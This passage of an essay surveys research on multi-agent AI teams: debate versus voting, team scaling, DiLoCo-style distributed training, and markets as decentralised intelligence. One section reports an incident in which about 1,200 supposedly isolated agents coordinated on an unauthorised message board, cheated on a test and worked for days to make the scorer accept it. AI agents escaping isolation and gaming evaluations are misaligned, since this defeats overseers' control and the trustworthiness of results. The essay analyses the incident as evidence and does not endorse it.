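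Kim and colleagues also report that independent teams amplified errors 17.2 times, decentralised teams 7.8 times and centralised teams 4.4 times. These figures estimate how much extra work coordination failures create, rather than how often teams fail. Independent teams failed at 63% of tasks, only about 1.2 times the 53% rate for single agents. Checking did reduce logical contradictions, which occurred at a rate of 9.1% in centralised teams, 11.5% in decentralised teams and 16.8% in independent ones.

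### When discussion makes a group worse

A team of five agents gets at least five attempts at a problem, so a fair comparison would give a single agent five attempts too. Sajjadi Mohammadabadi (2026), in *PACE*, reviewed nine studies with this in mind. Teams had beaten one attempt by a single agent in 123 comparisons, but in 53 of these the team's lead disappeared when the single agent could make several attempts.

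One of the nine studies, by Choi and colleagues, shows how this happens. A single attempt was right 67.0% of the time on average, and five agents that debated were right 71.5% of the time. But a majority vote among five separate attempts, with no debate, was right 74.7% of the time.

A simple model in *PACE* helps explain why. Suppose that in each round of debate a fraction $a$ of the agents with the wrong answer switch to the right one, and a fraction $b$ of those with the right answer switch to the wrong one. If a share $p$ of the agents are right, the share changes by

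$$\Delta p = a(1-p) - bp$$

so debate helps only while

$$p < \frac{a}{a+b}$$

If $a$ is 0.3 and $b$ is 0.1, the threshold is 75%. A group in which half the agents are right improves to 60% after one round, but a group that starts at 85% falls to 81%. This shows why stronger agents can gain less from discussion, although the model makes the unlikely assumption that agents switch at the same rates regardless of how many others agree with them.

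Kim and colleagues' analysis similarly suggests that extra agents stop helping once a single agent succeeds at about 45% of tasks. In 15 of 16 further cases, this rule correctly predicted whether the best team would beat a single agent, but the statistical relationship behind the 45% figure doesn't hold in their strictest test.

*Does Multi-Agent Collaboration Pay When Agents Serve Users?* (Yang and Shi, 2026) then tested the rule in about 7,950 simulated customer service conversations. Centralised teams scored 28 points lower on average than single agents built from the same models. Even in the two cases where the rule predicted that a team would help, the team lost by 13 and 22 points. Without a spending limit, the team at best matched the single agent, and used 5.5 times as much text to do so. However, a human manager would probably also have done badly in the orchestrator's position.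 The orchestrator couldn't see the descriptions of the tools it was asking another agent to use, and when told to change a record, that agent followed the order exactly only about a quarter of the time.

Discussion is more useful when agents know different things. If they have all read the same documents, talking can help them think but can't give them new information. Agents with different information also have to pass it on and understand what the others share. In one of Sajjadi Mohammadabadi's tests, each agent held only part of the evidence, and the agents that debated did worse than random guessing among the four possible answers.

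Large teams work better when their members can check each other's results. In *WybeCoder* (2026), agents write programs, prove them correct, and divide each job into smaller goals. Giving one team more computing was better than starting a second team until the budget reached about 1,200 model calls. For agents that worked in sequence, the limit was about 22 calls.

Adding more agents helps little if they are too alike. *Scaling Multi-Agent Systems with Prospect-State Propagation* (2026) reports a simulation in which going from 100 agents to 500 raised a score for realism from 81.8% to 82.0%, while a measure of the agents' diversity fell from 43.2% to 33.3%. With a design that preserved more of the differences between agents, the realism score rose from 82.9% to 85.3%. Lazer and Friedman's well-connected people also became too alike.

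### Training one model in many places

Developers can also spread the training of a single model across several sites. Normally, each group of processors works on different text, and the groups average their corrections to the weights after every step. For a model with 10 billion weights of two bytes each, a site must send about 20 gigabytes per step, which takes 160 seconds over a gigabit connection. If the step itself takes ten seconds, the processors are idle 94% of the time.

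DiLoCo, a method that Google DeepMind introduced in 2023, lets each site train its own copy for hundreds of steps before it sends anything. The sites then average their changes:

$$\Delta = \frac{1}{k}\sum_{i=1}^{k}(\theta_i - \theta)$$

Here $\theta$ is the set of weights every site started from, $\theta_i$ is the set site $i$ ended with, and $k$ is the number of sites. The method moves the shared weights in the direction of $\Delta$, adds some momentum from earlier rounds, and sends the result to every site for the next round. If the sites exchange weights every 500 steps, each round in the example takes 5,000 seconds of training, and the exchange adds 160 seconds, or about 3%. In the original experiments, eight sites that exchanged weights every 500 steps did about as well as ordinary training, though only with small models. A successor, Streaming DiLoCo, sends the weights in portions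 while training continues, and other methods compress them.

These methods make training over the internet practical, but on a far smaller scale than the leading companies use. In 2025 INTELLECT-2 used computers around the world to give an existing model of 32 billion weights further training by trial and error. Covenant-72B, which its participants finished training in March 2026, has 72 billion weights and learned from about 1.1 trillion tokens. Training takes roughly six calculations per weight per token, so the run needed about

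$$6 \times (7.2 \times 10^{10}) \times (1.1 \times 10^{12}) \approx 4.8 \times 10^{23}$$

calculations. Epoch AI's estimate for xAI's Grok 4, which came out in 2025, is about $5 \times 10^{26}$, or roughly 1,000 times as many.

Low-communication training methods such as DiLoCo make it easier to build an AI from scattered computers, but they don't preserve variety as islands do. Each copy of the model learns from different text and drifts away from the others until the next exchange averages them back into one model. Whoever organises the run still chooses the data and design, so the resulting AI is no more decentralised in its decisions than one trained in a single data centre.

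### Twelve hundred agents and a message board

In most experiments, researchers design the teams that agents work in, but OpenAI's agents organised themselves during the attack on Hugging Face in July 2026. According to METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026), about 1,200 agents that should have been isolated from each other exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files on an unauthorised message board. About 700 of them joined the attack. Greenblatt (2026), one of the three investigators, writes in a summary with the same title that agents found a general way to cheat on the test they were taking within four hours. They then worked together for days on getting the scorer to accept it.

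A shared board greatly reduces the communication a large group needs. If 1,200 agents all had to talk to each other, there would be 719,400 pairs. With a board, an agent can post a discovery once and anyone can read it. The agents posted an average of about 58 messages and files each, though some probably posted far more than others. A board also connects everyone to everyone, as in the groups that did worse in the remedy game. That may have helped more than half of the agents settle on one project, but it may also have led them to neglect better ideas.

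The Hugging Face attack shows that hundreds of agents can coordinate for days without a human plan. Nobody compared them with a single agent or a smaller team using the same computing, so we don't know whether they did better. One incident also can't show how often agents would coordinate like this again. *When Agents Coordinate* (2026) reports an experiment in which researchers ran the same teams twice with identical instructions. The results were most likely to differ between sessions when the task left the agents free to organise themselves, as the agents in the attack were. Investigators also studied the attack because it went so badly wrong, so it is a poor guide to what agents usually do when they can talk to each other.

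The agents were also working on the same kind of test for the same company. Systems from rival firms might compete for resources, hide their discoveries or deceive each other. The incident is therefore good evidence that isolation can fail, but weaker evidence that AI systems in general would unite against humans.

### Whether markets and science are already superhuman

According to one view, an AI would beat humans by being a large, integrated system whose parts communicate far better than people do. Human speech carries about 39 bits of information a second, and a gigabit connection carries about 25 million times as much. A thought experiment supporting this view involves 15 cats that trade by dropping treats down a chute. Together they have about as many synapses (connections between neurons) as one human, but they could never learn algebra by trading.

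The opposing view is that humans already belong to a decentralised superhuman intelligence. No single person knows how to make a phone from raw materials, but a market of millions of people makes phones every day. In Friedrich Hayek's example, when tin becomes scarce, its price rises and manufacturers all over the world use less of it, without needing to know whether a mine has closed or somebody has found a new use for the metal. Michael Polanyi similarly compared scientists to people working on a huge jigsaw puzzle, each watching where the others put their pieces. *A Society of Researchers* (2026), a paper on designing institutions for AI researchers, cites Polanyi's essay.

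The cats illustrate why pooled brainpower is worth little without good connections. But human traders can already do algebra, so they have much more to offer each other than cats do. A high-bandwidth connection also doesn't make an AI integrated. Most teams of agents still communicate by writing text to each other, and Kim and colleagues suggest that sharing their internal calculations directly might be more efficient. If that worked, the integrated AI would be more plausible, but its parts might converge on a bad idea even faster.

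Markets and science can do things no individual can, but neither depends on its members being human. They therefore give humans less protection from being outcompeted than they may seem to. Buyers looking for the cheapest supplier will choose an AI if it is cheaper, and a scientific journal can publish a correct proof whoever wrote it. If AI systems become better traders and researchers than people, markets and science could become more capable while humans contribute less to them.

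### When separation helps an AI adapt

Suppose an AI manages wheat farms on four continents and a new fungus appears. If it uses the most promising treatment everywhere and that treatment fails, it could lose the whole harvest. If it tries a different treatment on each continent, it will probably lose part of the harvest, but it can use the most successful treatment everywhere the next season. Trying separate approaches is worthwhile here because nobody knows in advance which treatment will work best, the farms can test treatments independently, and the AI can tell which one worked. Separate approaches would help much less with a job like moving grain through a single port, where each step depends on the last and two independent plans might send two ships to the same berth.

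The wheat AI could switch between these arrangements, keeping its farms separate while they experimented and then connecting them to share the results. To benefit, it would have to avoid copying the first promising result and make the farms try different treatments, since identical copies of one model would tend to choose the same one. An AI that nobody directed might not do either, because each part could do better in the short run by copying whichever part was ahead, as the students did.

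Human institutions benefit from separation in the same way. In 2020, companies pursued several kinds of COVID-19 vaccine at once. Merck abandoned both of its candidates in January 2021, but by then other companies had working vaccines. People also differ from each other without anyone arranging it. But good ideas spread slowly among them. In two Iowa communities that sociologists studied, hybrid maize took about 13 years to spread from the first farmers to nearly all of them.

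People can lose the benefit of decentralisation too. By 1970 most American maize shared a genetic trait that made seed cheaper to produce but left the plants vulnerable to a strain of leaf blight, which destroyed about 15% of the national crop that year. Similarly, if most insurers, farms and laboratories take advice from the same two or three AI models, they will adapt faster to problems the models handle well, but they may all make the same mistake when the models are wrong.
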